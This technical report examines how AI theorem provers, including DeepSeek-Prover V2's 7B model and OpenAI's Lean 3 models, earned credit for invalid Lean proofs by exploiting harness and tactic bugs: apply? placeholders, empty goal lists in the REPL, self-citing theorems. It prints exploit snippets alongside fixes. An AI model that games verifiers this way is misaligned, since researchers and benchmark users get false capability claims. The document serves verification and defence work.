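The evidence is weaker for the 2007 problem because the printed proof has an indentation fault and Zhu could not get it to run. Zhu thought that DeepSeek might have introduced the fault when typesetting the paper, and that the proof relied on the same `apply?` trick. RexWang counted it as one of the three cases. The 2005 proof is the clearest of the three, since Zhu ran it and got no warnings or errors.

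### Which versions of Lean had the fault

The original fault was present up to Lean 4.12.0. Zhu traced its disappearance in 4.13.0 to lean4#5402, which moved the check for hidden universe levels later and let elaboration continue after that error. After this change, Lean added `f` to the environment with its placeholder and issued the `sorry` warning. A harness with the same rule as DeepSeek's would have rejected all three proofs on 4.13.0.

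DeepSeek was still using Lean 4.9.0, which was about ten months old, when the current release was 4.19.0. Before anyone noticed the bad proofs, some readers had criticised the choice of version because it excluded some benchmark problems. Poiroux thought DeepSeek had stayed on the old version because it had built its tools and datasets around a fixed version of Mathlib and its own copy of the REPL.

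The change in 4.13.0 did not stop `apply?` from leaving a synthetic `sorry` without logging an error. Zhu went looking for another error that the placeholder could hide, and found one that still worked in the latest stable and nightly versions:

```lean
partial def g :
  have : False := by apply?
  False := g
```

The keyword `partial` lets a function call itself without a proof that it stops. `g` is not a function, so Lean should have raised an error and also warned about the `sorry`, but it did neither. Zhu reported this on 3 May as lean4#8212, and on 5 May Morrison wrote that lean4#8231 had fixed it, in time for the third release candidate of 4.20.0. Nobody in the thread knew of a prover that had used this variant.

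### How a model could come to use the combination

Zhu at first thought that the strange universe levels were a coincidence. After the small example showed that the levels were essential, Zhu pointed out that the 7B model had used `Cardinal.toNat` "completely out of the blue" and concluded that it had discovered and exploited the fault.

In a paragraph headed "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", Ren and colleagues reported that the 7B solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671B did not, which raised DeepSeek's combined total from 49 to 62. They too had noticed in the outputs that the 7B often used `Cardinal.toNat` and the related lemma, but they suggested that this helped with problems about finite cardinalities. They chose the two proofs in the appendix as examples. Zhu thought the paragraph needed rewriting, since the skill was apparently exploiting a bug in the proving environment.

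DeepSeek's training method helps explain this. The 13 problems came from the 7B model's quicker mode, in which it writes Lean code without first reasoning in words. DeepSeek trained that mode partly by expert iteration. In each round, the current model attempts problems that no earlier round has solved, and the attempts that pass verification become training examples for the next model. A single false accept on a hard problem could therefore become one of those examples. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, with 32 attempts at each theorem.

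Rute was surprised that the model hadn't used `apply?` more, since the tactic could apparently solve everything. Leni Aniva guessed that DeepSeek hadn't trained the model for long enough. Zhu's later findings suggest another reason. `apply?` alone gave a warning, so a model received no reward for using it unless the proof also contained a stray universe level.

The results in the paper also point to false accepts among the 7B's PutnamBench solutions. With both models in the quicker mode, the 7B beat the 671B on PutnamBench at every number of attempts. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate textbook problems, the order was the other way round:

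| Model (quicker mode) | Attempts per problem | PutnamBench problems solved | ProofNet problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 32 | 11 | 21.6% |
| 671B | 32 | 9 | 23.8% |
| 7B | 128 | 15 | 23.1% |
| 671B | 128 | 11 | 27.2% |
| 7B | 1,024 | 23 | 24.7% |
| 671B | 1,024 | 16 | 31.2% |

The 671B was also ahead in this mode on miniF2F, CombiBench (combinatorics problems) and ProverBench (compiled by DeepSeek), but not on PutnamBench. Without the 13 extra problems, the 7B would have solved 10 PutnamBench problems at 1,024 attempts, well below the 671B's 16 and in line with the other benchmarks. The 7B's count also more than doubled between 32 and 1,024 attempts, as one would expect if a rare false accept had more chances to occur. In the slower mode, where the 7B reasons before it writes the proof, its count rose only from 9 to 11.

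None of this shows that all 13 were false. DeepSeek never published those proofs, apart from the two in the appendix.

### How many results were affected, and which model was responsible

One of the 439 released miniF2F solutions relied on the fault, and later audits of the full set found no others. That proof is in the validation half, so it does not affect the paper's main miniF2F result, 88.9% on the test half. Removing it lowers the validation count from 222 to 221 out of 244, or from 91.0% to 90.6%.

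For PutnamBench, readers could examine only the two printed proofs, both by the 7B model. DeepSeek advertised the 671B model's score of 49, and the 7B model's extra problems counted only toward the combined total of 62. Press coverage did not distinguish between the two models' results. InfoQ's *DeepSeek Launches Prover-V2 Open-Source LLM for Formal Math Proofs* (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, who wrote that discussion among Lean users "suggests the PutnamBench proofs are nonsense" because of an implicit `sorry`. That fairly described the 7B model's two printed proofs, but there was no evidence that it applied to the 671B model's 49.

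On 6 May the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked in Jiang's thread how many PutnamBench problems the model had really solved. Rute answered that nobody outside DeepSeek knew for certain, but that the number was probably close to 49 because only one miniF2F proof had turned out bad and only the 7B model used the cardinal trick. The benchmark's maintainer later checked all 49 proofs and accepted them, but faults in two of the problem statements reduced the score to 47.

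DeepSeek revised its paper in the summer. According to GasStationManager, who described the changes in Jiang's thread in August, the new version acknowledges that the 7B model used the bug to pass "several" PutnamBench problems. DeepSeek has given no more exact number, and "several" could mean anything from the two known proofs to most of the 13. The revision also describes the behaviour as "noticeably absent" from the 671B model's outputs.

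The April version already contained almost the same phrase, but there it referred to the use of `Cardinal.toNat` and the related lemma. A proof can trigger the fault without either, as the miniF2F proof did with `Type*`, so the observation about cardinals doesn't establish that the 671B model never used the fault.

GasStationManager thought the 671B had in fact used it. DeepSeek had updated its archive of miniF2F solutions along with the paper, and the file with the `apply?` proof was gone. The paper's table of miniF2F problems solved by the 671B had also changed, with the validation count for algebra problems in the "Custom" category dropping from 18 out of 18 to 17 out of 18. Since the table was about the 671B, GasStationManager took the correction as evidence that the 671B had written the withdrawn proof.

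The table is weaker evidence than it looks. Its caption in the April version says that DeepSeek collected the validation results over the course of training and ran the finished 671B model only on the problems that remained. The table marks this last run's additions as "+2", and both are in the row for problems from AIME, an American high-school competition. All 18 of the "Custom" algebra problems were therefore solved in the earlier stage. In the text, Ren and colleagues credit that stage's 220 solutions out of 244 problems (90.2%) to two models working together. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, broke each problem into steps, and a 7B prover proved the steps. If that description is accurate, a 7B model probably wrote the withdrawn proof as well.

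The audit of the 49 PutnamBench proofs also supports DeepSeek's account, because a proof that depended on this fault would have failed it. However, the audit covered only the proofs that DeepSeek submitted, and the 671B produced many others during training. DeepSeek also trained both the 671B and the 7B on proofs from expert iteration, and trained the 7B on outputs that the 671B had produced during reinforcement learning. No public proof that relies on the fault is known to come from the 671B, but the public evidence can't rule out that the 671B used the fault during training.

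### A bug in Lean or a bug in the harness

Rute first thought that an AI agent had found and exploited a bug in Lean, and that this deserved to be much better known. At one point Rute called it a soundness bug. Patrick Massot objected that a soundness bug, strictly speaking, means the kernel accepts a proof of something false, and here the kernel had never received the proof. Massot thought the main fault lay in the AI pipeline, which didn't check whether the kernel had accepted the theorem. Rute withdrew the term and apologised for being too sensational.

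Part of this early argument was about a different bug, in the `#print axioms` command of newer Lean versions, which readers hadn't yet distinguished from the `apply?` case. After they told the two apart, the question of responsibility remained open.

Lean had dropped an error message, which Morrison called a bad user interface bug because Lean appeared to accept a proof of `False`. Morrison did not consider it a soundness bug, since nobody could use the result for anything. Morrison also held the pipeline responsible, since it should have confirmed that the theorem existed. Zhu had said much the same when reporting the bug.

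Rute did not think that this settled the matter. Few people had suspected that an ordinary tactic inside a proof could defeat so many of the usual checks at once. In Zhu's tests of a small example, VS Code showed no errors or warnings. The command `lake build --wfail`, which builds a project and treats every warning as a failure, succeeded. lean4checker, the standard tool for replaying compiled proofs, also succeeded, apparently because `f` wasn't in the compiled file. A team that replayed its proofs, as is usually advised, would still have accepted this one if it relied on the exit code.

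Any check that referred to the theorem by name would have exposed the fault. On Lean 4.9.0, `#print axioms` reports that the theorem doesn't exist. Morrison and Rob Lewis also tried Lewis's autograder, which marks students' Lean homework and looks for each assigned theorem in the submission. On Lean 4.15.0 it reported that the proof contained `sorry`, and on 4.9.0 it reported that the declaration was missing.

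In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a set of requests to DeepSeek posted on 5 May, Rute (2025) recommended using all of these checks together. Rute described replay as the gold standard in general but acknowledged that replay alone would not have caught this case. Rute also asked DeepSeek to recheck every proof behind its benchmark claims, report any change in the scores, and move to a newer version of Lean. In Zhu's thread, Rute argued that Lean's developers should provide a robust, easy-to-use grading tool, because people will otherwise be lazy and not check properly.

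Participants also disagreed about the design of `apply?`. Zhu thought that the tactic shouldn't close a goal with `sorry` when it finds nothing that works. Massot didn't want to help AI agents by making Lean less pleasant for people, and suggested an option that agents could turn on. Zhu replied that the change would help people too, and Rute agreed that a `sorry` from an unknown tactic is frustrating to track down. In favour of the existing behaviour, Eric Wieser explained that without the `sorry`, users would see an error about unsolved goals on the goal they were working on, or a warning that `apply?` had done nothing.

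The false accepts required both faults, but one was easier to avoid than the other. DeepSeek could hardly have predicted how `apply?` would interact with universe levels, and nobody in either thread could point to an earlier report of it. Confirming that a theorem exists takes one extra command per proof and doesn't require knowing which messages Lean might drop.

GasStationManager warned in reply to Rute's list that `#print axioms` would have caught this exploit but might miss the next one. GasStationManager therefore recommended that laboratories use the safest available checker in the training loop, even if it is slower, because an audit of the finished model can find a fault only after the laboratory has used the computing time.

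## "No goals" read as success in the REPL's tactic mode

DeepSeek's harness submitted whole proofs and inferred success from the absence of messages. A program that uses the REPL's tactic mode gets an empty list of goals, which looks like a more direct sign of success. VS Code shows "No goals" at the same point. Before April 2025, the community REPL gave tactic-mode searches no better sign of success than an empty goal list, and provers emptied the list with purported proofs of false statements such as 1 = 0.

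### What an empty goal list leaves open

Lean starts a tactic proof by creating a metavariable, a placeholder that has a type but no value. *LeanTree* (Kripner, Šustr and Straka, 2025), which presents a tool for step-by-step proof search, illustrates this with the theorem that a − b = a when b = 0, where the metavariable's type is the statement `a - b = a`. A tactic gives the metavariable a value, which may contain new metavariables. The open goals are the metavariables that still need values.

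If every tactic kept its accounts correctly, an empty list would mean a complete term. The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs* describes it that way: a proof is complete once a tactic succeeds and leaves no subgoals. But the list is separate from the term, and a faulty tactic can shorten the list without filling the hole. Patrick Massot wrote a tactic that does nothing else, in the thread Berlioz (2025), *fin_cases gives (kernel) declaration has metavariables*:

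```lean
elab "bad_tactic" : tactic => do
  Lean.Elab.Tactic.replaceMainGoal []
```

This replaces the current goal with an empty list of goals. Massot used it to "finish" both halves of a theorem about square numbers, and the kernel reported that the declaration had metavariables. Luis Berlioz had got the same message from an ordinary proof that used `fin_cases`. This tactic splits a claim about the members of a finite set into one case per member, but it had dropped some of the cases.

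A term with no holes can also be wrong, because two tactics may have filled them with incompatible values. The kernel catches both faults, so the same chapter of the Reference can say that a bug in a tactic leads at worst to a confusing error message, not to an incorrect proof. This holds only if the term reaches the kernel, which is normally the last step for a theorem in an ordinary Lean file but was missing from the REPL's tactic mode. Rocq's *proof mode* describes a final check like the one in ordinary Lean files, in which Rocq's kernel checks the term and its type when the user leaves proof mode.

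Tactics that lose track of a hole are not rare. In May, monbru (2025), in *found a "(kernel) declaration has metavariables"*, reported a lemma that had no goals left but that the kernel rejected as unfinished. Morozov (2025), in *Another '(kernel) declaration has metavariables' error*, got the same message in December with a different tactic. Someone working in an editor sees a puzzling red underline, but a program that reads only the goal list treats the proof as finished.

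### The false proofs in issue 44

Users of the REPL collected examples in issue 44 of its repository. On 9 April 2025 Matěj Kripner, of Charles University in Prague, reposted three of them in Morrison's thread. One is only three tactics long:

```lean
example : 1 = 0 := by
  cases 1
  rfl
  apply ?succ
```

Every natural number in Lean is either zero or the successor n + 1 of another number n. `cases 1` splits the goal into these two cases, replacing the 1 with each form. The `zero` goal is 0 = 0, which `rfl` proves. The `succ` goal is n + 1 = 0, which is false for every n. The split is valid, although it discards the information that the number was 1.

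The last line should therefore fail. `apply` proves a goal using the term that follows it, and according to the Lean Language Reference, `?m` refers to the metavariable named `m` if one already exists. `cases` has just created one named `succ`, so the line in effect uses the missing proof as its own proof. This removes the goal from the list and leaves the list empty, but the hole is still in the term.

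Kripner confirmed that command mode reports errors for these examples. In that mode, the elaborator runs checks at the end of a declaration and then the kernel runs its own, but tactic mode skipped both.

Another example also proves 1 = 0, and hides its hole in an underscore:

```lean
example : 1 = 0 := by
  cases' exists_ne 2 with n h
  simpa [] using h _
```

The first tactic obtains a number n and a proof `h` that n is not 2. In Lean, such a proof is a function that takes a proof of n = 2 and returns a contradiction. The second tactic applies `h` to a placeholder, which gives a contradiction, from which anything follows, but the proof of n = 2 is still missing. Kripner's remaining example has a different fault, which is that it cites the theorem it is supposed to prove.

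RexWang contributed a case where the statement is true. The problem, from a 2002 American competition, says that x² − 63x + k has two different prime roots and asks for k. The roots add up to 63, so they must be 2 and 61, and k is 122. The false proof multiplies both sides of k = 122 by the difference of two unspecified numbers, then simplifies. It never uses the fact that the roots are prime. Someone reading a list of solved problems would not notice the error, since a correct prover could have solved this one too.

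The REPL manual on Reservoir shows how a proof in tactic mode could go without a kernel check. It says a user can do nothing with a completed proof state, and it lists putting the tactics back in place of the original `sorry` as future work. The proof therefore never became part of a declaration that Lean could check.

These examples came partly from real searches. Kripner and colleagues report that their prover exploited the gap and found 12 incorrect proofs on miniF2F that the REPL accepted. If each is for a different problem, they cover about 2.5% of the benchmark's 488 problems. None counted towards the paper's results, because the team also checked every proof directly in Lean.

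OpenAI's researchers had run into the same problem four years earlier, in Lean 3. In June 2021 Stanislas Polu posted a model's proof in the thread Rute (2021), *Check for sorry in tactic proof*. The proof ended with "no goals", but the type of the finished term did not match the theorem. Damiano Testa reduced the example to a proof that 0 divides every natural number. Polu called the models "good fuzzers", after programs that find bugs by feeding odd inputs to software.

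Polu then changed lean-gym, OpenAI's interface to Lean 3, to check that the finished term had no metavariables, no `sorry` and the right type. The next day the models produced a proof that passed these checks. It relied on `undefined`, a constant that Lean 3 provides for writing tactics and does not allow in proofs. Polu began to write a check for that name, but Mario Carneiro advised against looking for `undefined` specifically and said the easy way was to send the definition to the kernel and see whether it gave an error.

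### The repair of April 2025

Kripner first asked whether the REPL could call the kernel after every tactic, which would reject a bad step immediately. Morrison replied that the kernel accepts only complete terms, and an unfinished proof still contains metavariables, so the REPL would have to wait until no goals were left before calling it. According to Auguste Poiroux, LeanDojo, an older interface to Lean, already worked this way, but its REPL was incompatible with Lean 4.12.0 and later. Poiroux had started a similar change to the community REPL some months before but got stuck. With Kripner's examples as tests, the work was ready within a day, and Morrison merged it on 10 April.

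Replies in tactic mode now include a `proofStatus` field, which is "Incomplete: open goals remain" while goals remain. Once there are none, the REPL assembles the term for the original goal, checks it for leftover metavariables, sends it to the kernel, and finally checks it for `sorry`. The status is "Completed" only if the term passes every step. Unlike the rule in DeepSeek's verifier, requiring "Completed" fails closed, so the harness rejects a proof if any step fails.

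Within hours of the merge, Poiroux found that the first version rejected a large class of valid proofs and opened a second change, which Morrison merged on 11 April. The second change also put the checks in their present order. The search for `sorry` had originally come earlier, and Kripner pointed out that a "contains sorry" status could then hide a kernel error. A harness with a good reason to tolerate the `sorry` would have tolerated the kernel error too.

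Poiroux also maintains a fork of the REPL that backports new features to old versions of Lean, and added the proof checks there for every version from 4.7.0-rc1 to 4.19.0-rc2. A team that wanted to stay on Lean 4.9, as DeepSeek did, could therefore have used the checks.

### Why `have` still caused false rejects

Long proofs usually state an intermediate claim, prove it and then use it. The tactic for this is `have`. A search program often states the claim first and proves it later, using `by sorry` as a placeholder. In Kripner's minimal example, the theorem to prove is 1 = 1. The program first uses `have` to state the claim 2 = 2, with `sorry` as its proof, and then sends `rfl` twice, once for the claim and once for the theorem.

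After the `have`, the REPL returns two proof states. State 1 holds the intermediate claim, 2 = 2. State 2 holds the main goal, 1 = 1, with the claim available as a hypothesis. Each `rfl` proves its goal, but neither reply has the status "Completed".

The two states are independent copies, so a proof found in one does not change the other. Closing the claim in state 1 leaves the main goal as a hole in that state's term, and the claim's proof in state 2's term is still `sorry`. Kripner wrote that false rejects occurred essentially every time a proof branched like this.

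If a harness has its own record of a valid proof of the claim, it can treat "contains sorry" as success, since the kernel check comes first. It cannot do the same with "contains metavariable(s)", because invalid proofs can also produce that status. Poiroux suggested proving the claim first and then sending the `have` again with the real proof in place of `sorry`. This works with the REPL as it stood at the time, but it requires repeating the step.

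Kripner proposed a deeper change, checking only what the latest tactic had added. The REPL would take the value that the tactic gave to a goal and replace each goal still open with `sorry`, so that the kernel could check it. Any other metavariable would be an error, because no later tactic would fill it. If every piece is correct, the whole term should be correct too, so the kernel would not have to recheck the earlier parts. The change would also have allowed the early rejection of bad steps that Morrison had ruled out for whole terms.

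Lean's internals complicated this. After `cases 1`, Kripner listed the metavariables in the value of the original goal and found nine. Two were the new goals, and the other seven had what Lean calls delayed assignments, values that it substitutes only later, so the two real goals weren't visible in the term where `sorry` had to go. The first draft did not work, but LeanTree includes an incremental check of this kind, and Kripner and Straka (2026) describe another in *NanoProof*, as part of the Lean interface they released with their later prover.

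### Keeping all the goals together

Pantograph avoids the `have` problem by not splitting the proof. *Pantograph* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, explains that when a tactic replaces the first of two goals with a new one, the second stays in the state by default. When Pantograph finds a `sorry` in a draft proof, it turns the placeholder into another goal, so no `sorry` remains in the term. The goal list becomes empty only after the program has dealt with the main goal and every intermediate claim. According to Leni Aniva's slides, *Proof Discovery as Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025), Pantograph then calls the kernel on the finished proof.

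A user can switch this default off to work on one goal at a time, but an empty goal list is then even weaker evidence of a complete proof than it is in the REPL. In the paper's example, the goal is 2 ≤ 5 and the first step is to find a number in between. After the user picks 3, the state has no goals, even though 2 ≤ 3 and 3 ≤ 5 are still unproven. The user has to bring those goals back with a separate command. According to the paper, Pantograph also cannot detect that a faulty tactic has discarded a metavariable until the end of the proof.

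On 21 April Poiroux posted a draft change that brought the grouped approach to the REPL, using Pantograph's own function for turning `sorry` into goals. For Kripner's example, the status after each tactic compares as follows:

| Tactic | Separate branches | Grouped goals |
|---|---|---|
| `have : 2 = 2 := by sorry` | Incomplete: open goals remain | Incomplete: open goals remain |
| First `rfl` | Incomplete: contains metavariable(s) | Incomplete: open goals remain |
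| Second `rfl` | Incomplete: contains sorry | Completed |

Two days later, the draft could also collect all the placeholders of a declaration in a file into one proof state, so that a program could start from a sketch with several gaps. Poiroux thought the REPL could offer both this approach and Kripner's, with a setting to choose between them.

The *Tactic Mode* page in the documentation for LeanInteract, Poiroux's Python interface, still marks the feature as experimental and warns that it may reject some valid proofs. Its sample code checks for the status "Completed". The tactic-mode example in the REPL's own manual still ends with `"goals": []` and doesn't show a status, so someone who wrote a harness from that page alone could easily repeat the mistake of reading "no goals" as success.

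### Which mistake to prefer

Poiroux kept the strict treatment of `sorry` because false rejects do less harm than false accepts when verifying proofs. RexWang disagreed in the case of proof search, where a false reject may close off a path to a correct proof. A program can catch a false accept later by rechecking the finished proof in command mode. RexWang also valued tactic mode for its speed and wanted benchmarks to show whether the extra checks were worth the slowdown.

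The two were largely talking about different stages. During a search, wrongly rejecting one step loses every proof that would have continued from it, while wrongly accepting a proof wastes one run in command mode. Once the harness returns its verdict, no later step corrects it. Poiroux accepted much of this and said the repair had exchanged a few false accepts for a few false rejects, which was "a bit annoying". Both Poiroux and Kripner supported an option to skip the kernel check. RexWang found the overhead of the April version low enough. The requirements Jason Rute set out in May for a general proof checker allowed a few false rejects in unsupported cases and no false accepts, but they applied to the final verdict.

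RexWang's plan needs a search that can continue after a failed recheck. Tricks like `apply ?succ` are short, so a search that favours short proofs will tend to reach them before a real proof. NanoProof, for example, gives shallower proofs a higher reward. A program that stops at its first empty goal list loses a theorem it might have proved if the recheck then fails. If the program also trains on the search's results, it has to recheck each proof before rewarding it.

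Several systems check proofs twice. Kripner and Straka check steps as they go and also export every finished proof as standalone Lean code. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a similar final run in command mode. Such rechecks have also become faster. In June 2025, Poiroux found that command mode can reuse its work on the opening lines of an earlier proof when a new one begins the same way, which reduces tactic mode's speed advantage.

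### A score of 99.83%

Five months after the REPL's repair, a model scored 99.83% on miniF2F with "proofs" that the kernel rejected. Gittis (2025) reported the score in *Potential tactic bug* and explained that all the proofs exploited the same bug. The figure can't be the share of miniF2F's 488 problems that were solved, since 487 would be 99.80%, and Gittis did not say how it was calculated.

The example in the post is a competition problem about powers of a complex number. The model's proof ignores the complex number. Leaving out a type annotation, its five tactics are:

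| Tactic | Statements left to prove |
|---|---|
| `exfalso` | False |
| `apply lt_irrefl 2` | 2 < 2 |
| `apply lt_of_lt_of_le` | 2 < ?b and ?b ≤ 2 |
| `bound` | ?b ≤ 2 |
| `positivity` | none |

`exfalso` replaces the goal with `False`, which makes sense when the hypotheses contradict each other, but here they don't. No number is less than itself, so a proof of 2 < 2 would prove `False`. The third tactic requires a number b with 2 < b and b ≤ 2, and no such number exists.

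The tactics nevertheless closed both halves by using a different b for each. `bound`, Mathlib's tactic for proving inequalities from their structure, proved 2 < ⌊2⌋ + 1, where ⌊2⌋ is 2 rounded down. This amounts to 2 < 3, which is true, but the proof left b without a value. `positivity`, which proves that quantities are positive or non-negative, could then turn b ≤ 2 into 0 ≤ 2 by setting b to 0. The kernel's error message shows that the term contains a proof of 2 < ⌊2⌋ + 1 where a proof of 2 < 0 is required.

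The holes in this proof do get filled, so catching the error requires a type check, not just a search of the finished term for metavariables. Because the proof starts by discarding the goal, nearly the same lines would "prove" almost any theorem, which accounts for the score.

Lean did report the failure, as a kernel error attached to the theorem's name at the top and marked with a red underline. Gittis had always checked proofs by placing the editor's cursor after the last tactic, where the panel shows "No goals". Edward van de Meent pointed out that the panel shows the error when the cursor is on the theorem's name. Gittis wrote that the "No goals" message had allowed the model to cheat, but did not describe the training harness, so it is unclear whether the harness used the REPL. A harness that required "Completed" from the repaired REPL, or that checked for errors in command mode, should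 have rejected these proofs.

Kevin Buzzard commented that checking whether one has proved what one meant to prove is subtle, and mentioned SafeVerify as a tool for this. Gittis answered that this case was simpler because the kernel had already unambiguously rejected the proof.

Van de Meent thought that `bound` had failed to compare the inequality it proved with its goal, a comparison that would have determined the value of b. Writing `exact by bound` instead forces the comparison, and `positivity` should then correctly fail. Van de Meent later suggested that `bound` should perhaps refuse any goal containing an unassigned metavariable. A moderator moved the thread to the Mathlib channel because `bound` belongs to Mathlib, and the discussion ended on 3 October without anyone posting a fix.

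## Theorems that were used to prove themselves

The kernel check that Morrison merged into the REPL on 10 April 2025 caught all the false proofs that Kripner had posted in the thread, but it still accepted a one-word proof of `False`. That proof cited the theorem it was supposed to prove. Lean had already stored the theorem with `sorry` as its proof, so the citation passed the kernel check.

Morrison's thread contains two proofs of this kind. Kripner posted the first and Auguste Poiroux the second:

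```lean
theorem self_application : 1 = 0 := by
  rw [self_application]

theorem ex : False := by
  exact?
```

The tactic `rw` takes an equation and replaces its left side with its right side in the goal. Given 1 = 0, it turns the goal 1 = 0 into 0 = 0, which it then closes automatically. `exact?`, a stricter version of `apply?`, searches for a theorem that closes the goal completely and fails if it finds none. No theorem in Lean's library proves `False`, so `exact?` should fail here.

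### How the theorem got into its own proof

Tactic mode has no separate request for stating a theorem, so a harness has to submit it with `sorry` first. For `ex`, the two requests are:

```json
{"cmd": "theorem ex : False := by sorry"}

{"tactic": "exact?", "proofState": 0}
```

They lead to an empty goal list as follows:

1. Lean elaborates the first request. The kernel accepts `sorry` as a proof, and Lean adds `ex : False` to the environment with the usual warning.
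2. The REPL finds the `sorry` in the record that Lean keeps of the elaboration. It builds proof state 0 from the goal and the context stored there, which includes an environment.
3. Lean's documentation describes this stored context as the one that holds after the elaboration step has run. By then `ex` is in the environment.
4. `exact?` searches that environment for a theorem that proves `False`, finds `ex`, and uses it to fill the goal.
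5. No goals remain.

The fault was in the environment that the REPL supplied to `exact?`. Finding theorems from the same file is useful in an editor, and recent release notes in the Lean Language Reference describe a change that lets `exact?` search without waiting for the kernel to finish checking those theorems.

The trick could work for any problem in a benchmark, true or false, because the stored theorem always has exactly the statement that the prover has to prove, so a single `exact?` could close it. No published score is known to have relied on this. Kripner and colleagues printed one of the 12 false proofs that their prover found, and the error in it is an underscore that Lean could not fill in, rather than a citation of itself.

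### Why the kernel accepted it

The kernel always checks a proof relative to an environment. Write E for the environment, t for the term and T for the statement. The kernel decides whether

E ⊢ t : T,

that is, whether t is a proof of T given the declarations in E. If E already contains a theorem c with the statement T, then the term c passes. For `ex`, the kernel looks up the stored theorem, sees that it states `False`, and compares this with the goal, which is also `False`.

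The kernel does not recheck the proof of `ex`, because it accepted that proof when Lean added the theorem. If it rechecked accepted proofs, it would have to go through large parts of Mathlib again for every proof that cites Mathlib. The kernel was correct to accept both proofs of `ex`, because the first theorem follows from `sorryAx` and the second proof follows from the first theorem.

The REPL also searched the finished term for `sorry`, but this didn't help either, because the term is just the name `ex` and the `sorry` is in the theorem stored under that name.

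Poiroux knew about the gap before the merge and removed the `exact?` case from the tests, which then passed. Kripner had already supported merging the change despite the gap because it blocked so many other false proofs.

### Recursion that Lean allows

Lean does allow a theorem to cite itself, provided that each citation is for a smaller case. This theorem proves that 0 + n = n:

```lean
theorem zero_plus : (n : Nat) → 0 + n = n
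  | 0     => rfl
  | n + 1 => by rw [← Nat.add_assoc, zero_plus n]
```

The last line proves the claim for n + 1 by citing `zero_plus` for n. Lean checks that the number gets smaller with each recursive call and turns the proof into an ordinary induction, so the term that reaches the kernel no longer mentions `zero_plus`.

Command mode rejects `self_application` because the theorem has no argument that could get smaller, so Lean cannot show that the recursion ends. The text of `ex` should also fail in command mode. Lean adds a theorem to the environment only after elaborating its proof, so `exact?` would find nothing that proves `False`.

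This difference probably also explains why Poiroux's first version of the kernel check caught `rw [self_application]` but missed `exact?`. While Lean elaborates a proof, the theorem's name refers to a temporary local assumption, which lets recursive proofs use the name before the theorem exists. `rw` builds a term from this assumption, which the kernel has never accepted. `exact?` searches stored declarations instead, and the one it found was already in the environment.

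### Two changes to the environment

Poiroux described the problem as "a question of which environment is provided to the tactic". The REPL's developers fixed it in two steps, neither of which made the kernel check stricter.

The first repair was already in place when Poiroux wrote the kernel check. It covers requests with an `env` field, which start from an existing environment. The REPL runs the tactic in that environment, which does not yet contain the theorem, so `exact?` cannot find `ex`.

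An initial command has no `env` field, so the REPL had no earlier environment to reuse and fell back on the stored one. The second repair made the REPL use an environment without the new theorem in this case too. Morrison merged the change containing this repair on 11 April. After that, Poiroux believed that tactic mode no longer accepted any invalid proofs.

Between the two repairs, a harness was already safe from `exact?` if it loaded the header first and then submitted each theorem with the resulting environment number. It was still exposed if it sent the imports and the theorem in a single request, or if its first command was a theorem that needed no imports.

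Without the change of environment, `exact?` would still have worked on initial commands. Kripner and colleagues leave this out when they credit the REPL's type check with removing all the false positives.

Going back to an earlier environment can remove too much. In REPL code for Lean 4.7, the first repair returns to the state before the whole request. If the request contains a lemma followed by the target theorem, the tactic loses access to both, and a valid proof that cites the lemma would fail. Kripner and colleagues keep whole files in their dataset because a proof can depend on any definition above it. The best environment is therefore the one immediately before the target, which includes everything above the target but not the target itself.

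The harness also has to supply the target theorem's name without making the theorem itself available, because some tactics create auxiliary lemmas named after it. In tactic mode on Lean 4.18 and earlier, such tactics could fail because the name was not available. LeanInteract's *Changelog* records a fix on 30 April 2025.

### Other ways to leave a copy of the target

The same false accept can occur in command mode. Suppose a harness first submits each statement with `sorry` to check that it compiles, and then submits the model's attempts in the environment it gets back. Lean rejects an attempt that reuses the name `ex`, because that name is taken. If the developer gets round this by renaming the attempts, the following proof goes through:

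```lean
theorem ex_attempt : False := by exact ex
```

Nobody has reported a harness with this exact design, but each step is ordinary Lean behaviour. The stored copy doesn't need to have the same name as the target or exactly the same statement. A more general theorem with `sorry` as its proof would also work. Leaks between attempts at different problems are a related danger, but this failure can happen with a single problem because the harness puts the unproved statement into the environment.

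Banning `exact?` would not prevent this. According to the release notes, the change to searches of the same file also affects `apply?`, `rw?` and one mode of `grind`. A model can also write the stored theorem's name itself, as described above.

The usual checks would treat `ex_attempt` as follows:

| Check | Result for `ex_attempt` |
|---|---|
| Remaining goals | None, so the check passes |
| Errors and `sorry` warnings | None, so the check passes |
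| Search of the proof term for sorryAx | Not found, so the check passes |
| Kernel check in the same environment | Passes |
| Axiom check on `ex_attempt` | Fails, because the list includes sorryAx |
| Command mode in an environment without `ex` | Fails, because `ex` is unknown |

The only `sorry` warning came with the harness's own first request. A harness that works this way has to ignore that warning, since every problem starts with one. VS Code's check marks for a successful proof would not help a human reader either, since according to the Lean Language Reference they appear even when a theorem depends on another that uses `sorry`.

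### When an axiom check helps

An axiom check catches `ex_attempt` because `#print axioms` includes indirect dependencies, and the proof depends on sorryAx through `ex`. In tactic mode, finishing a proof does not replace the original `ex`, which stays in the environment with its `sorry`, so `#print axioms ex` would list sorryAx for every attempt, including the valid ones. The harness therefore has to submit the finished proof as a new declaration and run the command on that. If the environment does not contain the stored copy of `ex`, a proof that cites it fails to elaborate before the axiom check runs, so the check is most useful when the harness has left the copy in place by mistake.

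The harness must also compare the proof's whole list of axioms with the three permitted ones. If a harness stated its problems with Lean's `axiom` command instead of `sorry`, a proof that cited the problem would depend on an axiom with the problem's name, and a search for `sorryAx` alone would miss it.

If the environment contains the target theorem with a complete reference proof, a model can cite it and pass even a strict axiom check, because the result uses only permitted axioms. The kernel has accepted a complete proof, so this is not a false accept, but the model gets credit for looking up the answer. The REPL's `allTactics` option could allow this. It returns a proof state for each tactic in a file, and in the code for Lean 4.7, those states use the environment stored after elaboration, which contains the finished theorem. In a test set built from these states, the prover could cite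 the theorem it was asked to prove.

Provers that work from a sketch are harder to check because they need placeholders. The sketch may leave several lemmas as `sorry` and use them to prove a main theorem, so the main proof can properly depend on `sorryAx` until the lemmas are finished. But if the search for each lemma runs in an environment that contains the whole sketch, the prover could use the main theorem to prove a lemma that the main theorem depends on, and each proof would pass the kernel on its own.

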